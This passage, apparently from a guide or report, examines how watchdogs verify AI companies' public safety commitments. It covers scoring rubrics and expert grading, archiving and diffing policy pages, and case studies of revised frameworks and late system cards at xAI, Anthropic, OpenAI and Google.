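They still think it is fair to score companies on what is public. The companies made these promises in public and have spoken in favour of transparency. For each indicator on the security of model weights, at least one company earned the point, so some disclosure must be possible. Anthropic, for instance, earned a point by indicating that its security standard includes an insider risk program. Disclosing that such a program exists seems unlikely to help anyone steal a model.

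This is a good argument that companies should say more, but it does not show that the ones that kept quiet left their models unprotected. A fair reading of Adobe's zero is that the company has published no evidence that it protects its model weights, which is not enough to accuse it of breaking its promise to do so. A scorer could make this clearer by recording "no public evidence" as a separate verdict and keeping "no" for cases where the evidence shows that a company failed to act.

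A company's silence may also reflect its size. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, averaged 74% in the conference version of the paper by Wang and colleagues, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members may be doing more, but they are also among the companies with the most staff to write system cards and policy pages, which also raises scores under a rubric based on documents.

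The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card published twice a year, leaves out how much companies invest in protecting model weights. The institute decided it could not assess this spending because companies rarely disclose it, so it chose indicators it could compare. A company that says nothing about the spending therefore loses no points in the index, while it gets a zero in the White House rubric. The institute's choice avoids unfair zeros, but it means the grade does not cover an important safeguard.

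Experts looking at the same evidence disagree about how to interpret missing information. When the Future of Life Institute asked reviewers to grade how companies treat whistleblowers, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at those companies. The institute also gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by the norms of countries where companies publish voluntary policies.

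Scores can also be unreliable when they rest on a company's word. Wang and colleagues accepted documents that companies wrote about themselves, and the Future of Life Institute says it must assume official reports are truthful. A company that describes an access control it doesn't enforce would receive credit under both methods.

### Asking the companies, and grading by panel

When public documents don't show whether a company kept a promise, a scorer can ask the company. A year after the first White House commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review contacted the seven original signatories and got answers from all except Inflection. Wang and colleagues don't describe contacting companies or letting them correct scores before publication. They read what eight of the companies had published about their own compliance, and sometimes disagreed with it. Meta, for example, said it had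 met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models. They counted that towards public reporting but not towards information sharing, which they took to require sharing more than what was public. A round of corrections might have caught the confusion over Palantir, but it would also have let companies fill gaps with claims that nobody outside could check.

The Future of Life Institute ran into that problem in its 2025 check of the Seoul promise. It listed Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", based on Anthropic's own survey response, and gave xAI's framework the same status. In the 2026 edition, xAI did not return the survey, and the institute listed its implementation as "in progress". The institute's reviewers also found that xAI's framework named nobody with the authority to make decisions, which left the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI's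 implementation may have worsened between the two editions, but the earlier status may also have been too generous.

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and 37 indicators. It used company documents, press reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they thought best. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. Anthropic came first with a C+, scoring 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4. OpenAI scored 2.28, which is a C in the table and a C+ in the text. The C fits the rest of the table, where scores round down and a C+ starts at 2.3. Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

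These grades cover safety practice in general, and only a few of the indicators concern promises. Two of the ten indicators on information sharing are odd measures of openness, because a company could be very open with the public without meeting either. One records whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and the other whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

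The panel did notice that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges to pause, which a promise-by-promise score can miss. In some cases, the Future of Life Institute reports, a pause now depends on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". None of the four would lose a point for this if they were scored only on whether they had published a framework and followed it, and a company might even find the weaker version easier to follow. The reviewers could mark the companies down only because they knew what the companies had promised in earlier frameworks.

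## Archiving policy pages and comparing versions

A company can replace a policy on its website at any time, so watchdogs keep snapshots (dated copies of a web page or file) to show what earlier versions promised. They compare two snapshots with a diff, which marks the words the company added, removed or changed. A diff can settle what the old wording was, which is often the first thing in dispute, but it can't show why the company made an edit or whether its behaviour also changed.

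### Capturing the pages

The checker starts with the documents behind the list of promises, such as safety frameworks, commitments pages and usage policies, and any change logs the companies publish. Less obvious pages can matter too. In its April report to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, Anthropic (2025) answered questions about its risk practices by pointing to sections of its Transparency Hub, a group of pages on its own website. Anthropic can edit those pages at any time, so later readers need copies saved at the time to know what it reported.

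Watching the page that links to a policy also helps, because a new version may appear at a new address. xAI put its June 2026 safety framework on a different server from the previous two versions, so a monitor that checked only the old file could have missed the new one.

The checker then sets a schedule for capturing the pages. Open Terms Archive, a project that records the terms of online services, has a collection for generative AI in the European Union. Since 11 November 2025, it has been scheduled to capture 56 documents from 11 services twice a day. The server is in Bremen, Germany, and the collection covers English text. A company can show different terms to visitors elsewhere, so the checker should record where each capture was made. The collection is meant to show how companies regulate the use of their products, so a checker interested in safety frameworks may have to add them.

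Twice-daily captures are useful because edits can come in bursts, even if companies revise these documents only a few times a year. According to ConductAtlas' *The June Privacy Rewrite*, OpenAI revised its privacy policy four times between 6 and 12 June 2026. ConductAtlas sells alerts about policy changes, so it has an interest in making them sound dramatic, but the point about timing holds. A weekly capture would have merged the four revisions into one, and nobody could have reconstructed their order.

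A small watchdog can track changes to policy pages without its own servers. MuckRock's *Klaxon Cloud* describes a free tool that sends an alert when a web page, or a chosen part of it, changes. The Marshall Project, a news organisation, released the original version in 2016 for its reporters. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (2026) has built a larger public archive that automatically finds and downloads updated policies and lets users compare them across companies. It also uses AI to check the quality of each new capture.

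For each capture, the checker stores the unaltered file, the time and a hash, which is a short string of characters computed from the file's entire contents. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. ConductAtlas uses SHA-256, a common method that produces 64 characters and is designed so that nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. If a company later disputes a snapshot, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the file has not changed since the checker stored it.

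A hash does not prove that the company ever published the file, since a dishonest checker could invent a policy and hash it. The best protection is to have an independent archive capture the page on the same day. Publishing the hash immediately also helps, because it shows that the file existed before any later dispute.

The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard covers more than edits. The Anthropic cases that Gallagher draws from it concern new and rewritten documents, while the OpenAI, Google and xAI cases mostly compare a release with the policy in force at the time, which requires more than comparing two versions of a page. Gallagher does not say how often Watchtower captures pages or how it stores its copies. A reader can check an entry about an edit by asking for the two dated files or looking for them in an independent archive.

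### Dating a change

Two differing snapshots of a policy page show that it changed between them, but not exactly when. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) for OpenAI's service terms lists the previous version at 10:30 UTC on 11 May and the current one at 00:04 UTC on 22 May. It labels the second time "change detected", meaning when ConductAtlas found the new text. Based on these two captures alone, OpenAI could have made the edit at any time in the ten and a half days between them.

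The timing of this edit matters little because it did not change the substance of the terms. But suppose OpenAI had loosened a safety rule during those days and released a model on 15 May. A watchdog could not tell from the two captures which rule applied that day, so it would be guessing if it accused OpenAI of breaking the old one.

ConductAtlas says it captures documents daily. If it did so here, it should have a copy of the old text from 21 May or close to it, which would narrow the window for the change to about a day. The record doesn't list such a copy. A watchdog should publish the time of its last capture of the old text, because that sets the earliest possible date for the change.

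The date printed on a page is an unreliable guide to when the page last changed. Anthropic keeps an archived copy of its commitments page labelled "Last updated Nov 19, 2024" (Anthropic, 2024). The copy mentions the launch of the Anthropic Economic Index, a study of how people use AI at work, which launched in February 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic therefore changed at least part of the page about three months or more after the printed date.

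### Sorting the edits

Before comparing versions, the checker strips out menus, buttons and layout so that changes to them don't clutter the results. For example, ConductAtlas recorded on 25 June 2026 that OpenAI had removed a language menu from its usage policies page, and on 29 June that the menu had returned. The policy itself had not changed. Stripping can also remove something important, such as a banner announcing that a new policy replaces this one, which is another reason to keep the original file.

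The checker then separates cosmetic edits, which change only the wording or presentation, from substantive edits, which change who must act, what they must do, when, or under what conditions. The length of an edit doesn't reliably show which kind it is, because a company can rewrite three pages without changing a promise, or narrow a promise by adding one word.

In the copy of its commitments page labelled November 2024, Anthropic wrote that it publishes a model card or addendum with "each new model release". In a copy dated 28 August 2025, Anthropic (2025) had changed this to "each new model family release", which could leave a later model in an existing family without a card.

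Anthropic may have made this change to correct an inconsistency, because the child safety section of the earlier copy already said that the company only publishes a model card with each new model family. A checker who compared only the changed paragraph in a diff would have missed that sentence and accused Anthropic of a quiet retreat, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

Another edit to the same page is easier to classify. In the older copy, Anthropic promises not to train its models on what users type by default, even in the free version. By July 2026, the page said that customers could opt out of training in their account settings, which implies that training had become the default for at least some of them. Nothing else in the older copy suggests such a change.

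Finally, the watchdog compares the substantive edits with the company's own account of what it changed. It can still criticise an edit that the company listed and explained, but it can't call that edit secret. If the company omitted or understated an edit, the watchdog has a separate finding about the company's candour. Signatories of the Seoul commitments agreed to explain changes to their approach publicly, so for them the comparison also checks whether they kept that promise.

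Watchdogs also need to check which document a company changed. Organisers of a protest once announced that OpenAI had changed its charter so it could work with the Pentagon. The charter was unchanged. OpenAI had instead changed its usage policy, which governs how customers may use its products.

### Three versions of xAI's framework

xAI's safety framework is a useful one to compare in full, because xAI made mostly small changes in one revision and rewrote much of the document in the next. xAI (2025) dated one version 20 August 2025, and xAI (2025) dated its replacement 30 December. The version from xAI (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026.

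| Passage | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on dishonesty | Below 1 in 2 on the MASK test | Unchanged | No figure in the sections on risk and release |
| Limit on answering restricted biology and chemistry questions | Below 1 in 20 | Unchanged | No figure in those sections |
| Tests for weapons and hacking knowledge | Four, each with a name and description | Unchanged | "may utilize public and internal benchmarks" for weapons; unnamed tests for hacking |
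| Harm the framework focuses on | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Four risk areas, with no such figure |
| Offensive hacking ability | xAI's models fall below a human professional | Unchanged | Frontier models can give attackers "meaningful uplift" |
| Attackers that security must stop | Motivated non-state thieves | Unchanged | Adds insiders and state-sponsored attackers |
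| Condition for release | The two numerical limits | Unchanged | Risks "determined to be acceptable" |

A raw diff of the August and December versions would mark changes throughout the document because xAI renamed it from the Risk Management Framework to the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and changed the abbreviation to match. A checker can remove most of these marks by replacing the old name and abbreviation with the new ones in the August text before comparing.

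The December text also has a footnote and a page number in the middle of a sentence about biology tests. Both come from the page break at the same point in the August PDF, so someone probably copied the text from the old document. The error doesn't change xAI's duties, but it suggests that xAI adapted the old text for a new purpose. xAI stated that purpose in an added sentence declaring that the framework complies with California's SB 53, which took effect days later.

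xAI made one substantive change in the stricter direction. In August it focused on requests that could foreseeably lead to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In December it replaced this with California's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A checker who looked only for deleted numbers would see that the hundred-death figure had gone and might report a weakening.

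The December version kept both release limits word for word. One allowed xAI to deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The limit was lenient, since a model could lie in nearly half of the test cases and pass, but an outsider could use a published score to determine whether a model met it. Gallagher accuses xAI of releasing a model that exceeded the limit.

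In the June 2026 version, the sections on risk assessment, release and safeguards no longer include the limits on dishonesty rates and on restricted biology and chemistry questions. xAI writes that it "utilizes a set of benchmarks" for loss-of-control risks, but it doesn't name MASK or any other test there. Under the new condition, xAI will go ahead only if the risks are "determined to be acceptable". The text mentions thresholds and risk tiers, but these sections give no numbers for them. A model with a dishonesty rate of 60% would have failed the old condition, but xAI could accept it under the new one after an overall judgment of the evidence.

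The new version is stricter in other ways. The condition covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it, and xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. The framework also adds harmful manipulation as a risk area and plans for theft by more capable attackers. xAI no longer relies on refusals alone to prevent hacking, as it did when it thought its models were less skilled than a professional. Some of these changes may reduce risk more than the MASK limit did. But outsiders would find it harder to show that xAI had broken the new framework, because so much now depends on xAI's own judgment.

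One of the weaker changes, easy to overlook, is the phrase "as appropriate", which xAI added in June to its statement that it continues to design and deploy a list of safeguards, including safety training and filters. The statement appeared in both earlier versions without that phrase.

The June text cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in footnotes and borrows much of the code's vocabulary, so xAI probably rewrote the framework to fit European rules. That would explain the new structure but not the missing numerical limits, which xAI could have kept. The text says xAI may change its approach as it gains experience, but to meet its Seoul promise, xAI would need to give a more specific reason for dropping the limits, either in the document or in a separate update.

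### The White House commitments on Anthropic's page

In November 2024 Anthropic published a page detailing 72 promises from the previous 16 months, according to *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* (Swift, 2024). In March 2025 The Midas Project noticed that the White House commitments of 2023 were missing from the page. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that the missing material included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to do research on bias. A separate set of White House commitments, on sexual abuse imagery, was still there.

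This was a real finding, and the timing made it look worse. President Trump had recently revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and some technology companies were removing language about diversity from their websites. Observers could reasonably suspect that Anthropic was dropping a promise that had become politically awkward.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in the thread where The Midas Project had posted its finding. He wrote that the edit "isn't a change in substance", that Anthropic was working on a fix, and that it was still following the commitments. People of Color in Tech took him to mean that Anthropic had removed the commitments by accident, though he does not quite say so in the words it quotes.

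Anthropic restored the commitments sometime between early March and 28 August 2025, when a dated copy lists them fourth among eight sets of promises. The copy labelled November 2024 also lists them fourth, but it doesn't help date the restoration more precisely. It mentions the Economic Index, so despite its label it could come from the weeks before the removal or from after the restoration.

The restored entry supports Clark's account, but Anthropic might not have restored it without the complaint. A company does not withdraw from the White House commitments by editing a web page, so the missing entry that The Midas Project found was weak evidence that Anthropic had abandoned the promise. To show that it had, the group would have needed a statement from Anthropic or evidence that the company's conduct had changed.

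Anthropic last updated the page on 23 July 2026. It still introduces a list of voluntary commitments and links to archived copies from 2025 and 2026, which make it much easier to compare versions. However, a text-only capture of the July page keeps the list's heading but loses every entry. Compared with the August 2025 copy, the capture would appear to show that Anthropic had deleted all eight sets of commitments, even though other parts of the page still cite the Seoul commitments. The rest of the page doesn't show whether the 2023 White House commitments are still listed, because even the older copies mention them only in the list. To find out, a checker would have to open the page in a browser and save what appears.

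### OpenAI's April 2025 revision

OpenAI published a revised Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further on a narrower set of examples. He wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

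AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the old version, in which OpenAI promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", without any safeguards in place. Testers would have trained the model to be as helpful as possible with, say, a biological attack, and then measured how dangerous it had become. Without such a test, a company may underestimate what someone who stole the model could do with it.

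Stein-Perlman adds that OpenAI had ignored this part of the promise while it was in force. If he is right, deleting it may not have changed OpenAI's testing, and the more serious complaint would be about the period before April 2025, when the promise was still in the framework.

Stein-Perlman makes the same complaint about audits. OpenAI promised in its old framework that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. Under the new one, outside evaluation happens if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. He calls the new version "weaker but more honest" because he thinks OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise.

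Comparing the two texts supports the word "removed" in Adler's post, but "quietly" is a separate claim. To test it, a checker would search OpenAI's own account of the revision, including any list of changes, for a mention of fine-tuned models. Goldman and Kahn do not say whether OpenAI disclosed the deletion, and they report no reply from the company on the point. Until someone makes that check, "quietly" should remain Adler's description.

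Adler said he was happy to see the framework updated, and Stein-Perlman thought the new version was clearly better than the old one, though still inadequate. Counting only deletions would have missed what OpenAI added, which included material on the risk that a model might act against the company's wishes while its own staff were using it. The old framework had only one sentence on that subject.

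The press coverage also shows why a checker should read the policies themselves. Goldman and Kahn write that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing a "high risk" one with suitable precautions. The two labels measure different things, so the change may be smaller than it sounds, though the new rule may still be looser. Under the old plan, OpenAI tested a model again after adding safeguards, so a "medium" result could already reflect them. In the new framework, "High" describes what the model can do before safeguards limit it.

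Similarly, the article says OpenAI might release a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. But the line it quotes from the framework is about a rival's "high-risk" system, and OpenAI writes only that "we may adjust our requirements". According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI also promises that if it does so, it will keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information that supports this.

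OpenAI did explain its decision to stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It said it would handle that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring use. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called the decision a mistake, while an anonymous safety researcher thought it reasonable because persuasion is hard to test in advance. Watchdogs now have to monitor the terms of service as well, because part of the promise has moved there.

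### An announced change at Anthropic

Anthropic explained its largest revision, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in a blog post in February 2026. News outlets soon covered the change, including Bloomberg in *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026). A diff is still useful when a company announces a revision itself, because it shows how much the policy changed.

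Summaries of the change differ. Gallagher writes that Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. ArcaMax reports more narrowly that Anthropic will no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believes it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. On ArcaMax's account, some form of the pause survives, but it depends on whether Anthropic believes it has such a lead. A watchdog should quote the old and new clauses side by side instead of choosing between the summaries.

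Anthropic justified the change by arguing in the blog post that governments had come to prioritise competitiveness and that safety had made little headway at the US federal level. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping wouldn't help anyone and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*). Engadget pointed out that Anthropic had just raised $30 billion, so it had a strong commercial reason to keep going.

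Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting otherwise could have forced a very costly slowdown. He did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. If the pressure was as strong as he describes, a strict promise could have made the company's test results less trustworthy. Gallagher accepts that the pressure was real but concludes that such rules fail when they bind only one company.

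The revision also has to be read alongside the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published for SB 53 in December 2025. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic says the framework explains its approach to reducing the risks, which is compatible with Gallagher's criticism because a company can explain its approach without binding itself to it.

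Weakening the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy may not break any law, so a watchdog that monitored only that policy could miss the edits to other documents that are most likely to matter to a regulator.

### How a comparison goes wrong

Archiving software fails to capture some pages properly. A site may block automated visitors or require a login, and text that appears only after a reader clicks can be missing from the stored copy, as happened with the entries on Anthropic's page. Even an organised collection has documents it can't capture reliably, and Open Terms Archive asks volunteers to help "restore failing terms". A failed capture should count as missing data, because if the software stores an error page as the policy, the next diff will wrongly show that the company deleted the whole text.

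Public web archives may rebuild a page from parts they saved on different days, so a capture can combine an old policy with a newer menu or list. Two independent captures are safer evidence for a serious allegation, and a PDF that the company published is safer still.

Gaps between captures hide some changes. If a company posts a new clause on Monday and withdraws it on Wednesday, weekly snapshots taken on Fridays will not show it. A single capture can also be unfair to the company, because a web editor's mistake that lasted an hour looks the same as a deliberate policy that lasted six days. This is a good reason to check the page again before publishing.

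Companies also move text within a document, which a simple diff shows as a deletion and an addition. In its June 2026 framework, xAI moved the paragraph calling loss-of-control scenarios "speculative" from the introduction to the safeguards section, almost unchanged. Readers can usually catch this by searching the new version for a distinctive phrase from the old one.

Changes are harder to describe when text has moved to a place with different consequences. OpenAI's old framework put nuclear and radiological weapons in a main risk category with biological and chemical ones. The revised category covers only biology and chemistry, but AI Lab Watch found nuclear and radiological risks on a new list of "Research Categories". It would be wrong to say that OpenAI deleted these risks, but too generous to say only that it moved them, because OpenAI promises to publish its evaluations for the main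 categories but not for the research ones.

In August 2025, Anthropic's commitments page described the Responsible Scaling Policy as having thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By July 2026, the page mentioned only chemical and biological weapons in connection with that policy, and listed all four under the Frontier Compliance Framework. Someone who checked only the voluntary policy would report that Anthropic had stopped assessing nuclear risks, when it had put them in the document it wrote to comply with the law.

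## Checking releases against promised dates and reports

A watchdog can check some promises without knowing how dangerous a model is or whether its tests were any good. If a company said it would publish a document, anyone can look for it and, if the company named a date, check whether it came out on time.

The checker records the dates when the company released the model and published the report, then rereads the promise to see which releases need a report and how soon. Most of the difficulty is in identifying the release date, because a company may open a model to a few testers, then to the public under a label such as "experimental" or "preview", and declare it finished months later. It's best to record every stage, since the company and its critics will probably count from different ones.

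News reports are a poor source for these dates, and dated files and archived captures are safer. In August 2025, both Fortune and TIME placed the Seoul summit in February 2024, three months too early. Çelebi (2025) writes in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that xAI released a draft at "the AI Seoul Summit in February", but the February summit was in Paris.

### xAI's three months

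xAI set the deadline for its safety framework itself, which makes this the cleanest case. In a draft whose file title carries the date 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that it planned "to release an updated version of this policy within three months". That gives 10 May. The full framework is dated 20 August, 102 days later.

The Midas Project quickly noticed that xAI had missed the deadline. The draft set a three-month deadline, so the check required only working out the date and looking for a new version. Çelebi reported the finding on 14 May, four days after the deadline, without a comment from xAI.

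xAI (2025) repeated the three-month promise in another copy of the draft, titled 20 February. Counting from that copy moves the deadline to 20 May and cuts the delay to 92 days. xAI had also added an exception that let its model Grok answer dangerous requests if the information was easy to find online. xAI could have argued that this edited copy was the "updated version", delivered in ten days. That argument would be weak, since xAI still called the document a first draft and promised an update. Because "plan" is weaker than "will", the fair charge is that xAI missed its own announced schedule.

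Gallagher writes that the August version came six months past xAI's "self-imposed deadline for the Seoul Commitments", but this confuses two deadlines. The deadline xAI had agreed with two governments was the Paris summit in February, 191 days before the full framework came out. Its self-imposed deadline passed in May.

xAI missed the Seoul deadline only if its draft doesn't count as a framework. xAI had left the thresholds blank, writing "X%" followed by an example, and applied the draft only to models "not currently in development". The Seoul signatories had promised to set thresholds, so The Midas Project had good reason to count xAI among the companies that fell short. That is a judgment about the draft's contents and doesn't affect the 102-day count.

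### OpenAI's scorecard

Companies rarely set a deadline when they promise to publish something. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 18 December 2023, OpenAI (2023) promised to "maintain a dynamic (i.e., frequently updated) Scorecard" showing the level of risk in each category, before and after safeguards. OpenAI didn't say when it would publish the first one.

When OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, it wrote only that the model did not score above medium risk in any category. Readers couldn't tell which categories were medium and which were low. Stein-Perlman complained about this repeatedly. In *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard*, posted in early August, he reported that OpenAI had added a "Risk Scorecard" section to the GPT-4o page, but with one overall rating instead of a rating for each category.

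The new section was labelled "Updated May 8, 2024". Stein-Perlman listed archived copies of the page from 13 May, 24 July and 26 July, and only the last had the section. OpenAI therefore added it in late July but dated it five days before the model's launch. The date may be when OpenAI finished its assessment.

Five days after the post, OpenAI published the ratings by category in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August, 87 days after the release. Stein-Perlman welcomed the card, though he found that it gave little detail about the tests. He had written that a delay would probably have been fine if OpenAI had admitted it was behind schedule and explained its plan. He was annoyed that the company took credit for following its framework when it had not published what the framework required. His post may have led OpenAI to publish sooner, or the card may have been nearly ready anyway.

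### An "experimental" model for everyone

On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use, under the label "Experimental" and without a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found that Google still had not published one on 9 April, a week after a spokesperson first told them it was "forthcoming".

Google published a card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and added details of specific evaluations on 28 April, 34 days after it. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* gives these dates and links to archived copies of the card from 17 April and 2 May. Together, the 9 April article and the 17 April copy show, without relying on Google's word, that the card appeared between those two dates.

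Google did not dispute the dates. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published the card because this was an experimental release. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the production launch. According to TIME, she explained that such releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way and improve it with users' feedback. Yet days earlier Google had opened this one to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

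Whether the card was late depends on the starting date. It was 22 days late counting from 25 March, but exactly on time counting from 16 April, when Google began offering what PauseAI describes as essentially the same model under the label "Preview".

The wording of the White House commitments favours the earlier date. Google promised reports for "all new significant model public releases", with no exception for experiments, and a model that anyone can use for free is a public release in the ordinary sense. But neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline, so Google can answer that it owed a report and delivered one. Fifteen days after the release, Nolan and Kahn wrote that the missing card "reneges on previous commitments", which was a stronger claim than the wording could support at that point. Still, a safety report loses much of its value if the company can take as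 long as it likes, and most people who read the promise would have expected the report at launch. It is fair to call the report late, but the claim that Google broke its promise is still an allegation, and Google told TIME and Fortune that it was fulfilling its commitments.

The sixty British lawmakers who accused Google that August had a somewhat stronger case under another Seoul promise, which was to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing a model's risks. In April Google had not answered Fortune's questions about whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and PauseAI had called the silence an explicit violation. In August Google told TIME that the institute had received the model, but only after the public release, and named three other testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google had therefore given at least part of the explanation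 by the time the lawmakers' letter appeared, five months after the release.

A strict rule that every report must appear on launch day would have drawbacks too, because staff might rush the tests to meet the deadline. A promise to publish within a month, for example, would leave time for the work and still let outsiders check whether the report was late.

### Grok 4 and GPT-4.1

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card. xAI did not respond when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, denied that it had done no testing. He said xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

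On 29 August TIME wrote that xAI had yet to release any safety report for Grok 4, but this was probably out of date. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI published its first model card at about the same time as its August framework. If this was Grok 4's card, it came at least about five weeks after the release, since Nolan wrote on 17 July that the model was already out.

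It's harder to find a promise that xAI broke here. The company never signed the White House commitments, and the Seoul text has no deadline for reports. In its February draft, xAI said only that it "may publish" test results, and the draft might not have covered Grok 4 anyway. Critics had a better case based on industry custom, which Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, relied on when he called the lack of reporting "reckless". Watchdogs now have more to check, because xAI has since said on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes detailed model cards for each of its frontier models, though it doesn't say how soon.

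OpenAI said it would not publish a report for GPT-4.1. It released the model only to developers on 14 April 2025, with scores above GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding tests (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). The next day, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would continue to publish its findings "with each frontier model release".

The word "with" in OpenAI's promise is unusually exact about timing, but "frontier" lets OpenAI decide which releases the promise covers. OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini with a system card, but it didn't count GPT-4.1 as a frontier model. Comparing dates therefore can't show whether OpenAI broke its promise on GPT-4.1 until someone shows that the model was a frontier model.

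| Document | Clock starts | Document appears | Gap | Did the promise set a date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's safety framework | 10 May 2025 (xAI's deadline) | 20 August 2025 | 102 days | Yes, "within three months" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o ratings by category | 13 May 2024 (release) | 8 August 2024 | 87 days | No |
| OpenAI's report on Deep Research, a research tool | February 2025 (release) | 22 days later | 22 days | No |
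| Google's first Gemini 2.5 Pro card | 25 March 2025 (free public access) | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | No |
| Google's details of the Gemini 2.5 Pro evaluations | 25 March 2025 (free public access) | 28 April 2025 | 34 days | No |
| xAI's Grok 4 card | By 17 July 2025 (release) | Probably about 20 August 2025 | About five weeks or more | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 report | 14 April 2025 (release) | OpenAI declined to publish one | None | Only for "frontier" models |

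Only xAI's framework missed a date the company had set. The other gaps are measured from a model's release, and calling those reports "late" assumes that they should have come out with the model.

### Deep Think and the question of what is new

Counting days also requires agreement that there was a new model to report on. The Midas Project and Google disagreed about this in February 2026.

Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini models for problems that need long reasoning. On 12 February Google released an updated version that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, according to Gallagher. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. Google had published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) three months before the Deep Think update. The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations.

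A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch". Both statements could be true if Google relied mainly on the old tests and ran some extra ones. But in the second statement, Google didn't name any of the extra tests or give their results.

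A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had been running on a new model, and that for seven days users "appear to have had access to an unannounced frontier model".

Anyone can look up the release dates, the scores and the new card, but Google's two answers come from The Midas Project's account of the exchange. The group inferred which model is behind Deep Think, and Gallagher presents this as an inference. It's plausible, because a large jump in performance came just before a new model. But the scores compare a mode built for long reasoning with the ordinary model, so the extra reasoning may explain part of the difference. The previous version of Gemini 3 Deep Think would be a fairer baseline, but Gallagher doesn't give its score.

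Google might also have trained Deep Think further without switching to a new base model. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes additional training that improved an earlier Deep Think's reasoning. The card also counts against Google, because it shows that the company once thought a version of Deep Think deserved its own card. To settle the question, a checker would need a statement from Google about which model ran Deep Think on 12 February. The obvious places to look are the announcement and model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

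Part of the complaint holds even if the inference is wrong. Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was in force at the time, according to the version dates on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. Gallagher quotes the framework as committing Google to evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". An update can do that without a new underlying model. If the improvement was material, which seems likely, Google couldn't keep this promise by citing only tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

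Google's second answer might be enough, though, because the commitment Gallagher quotes is to evaluate, and Google says it did. To find a promise to publish, a checker has to go back to the White House text. That text covers "new significant" models, so it matters a great deal whether Deep Think ran on a new one.

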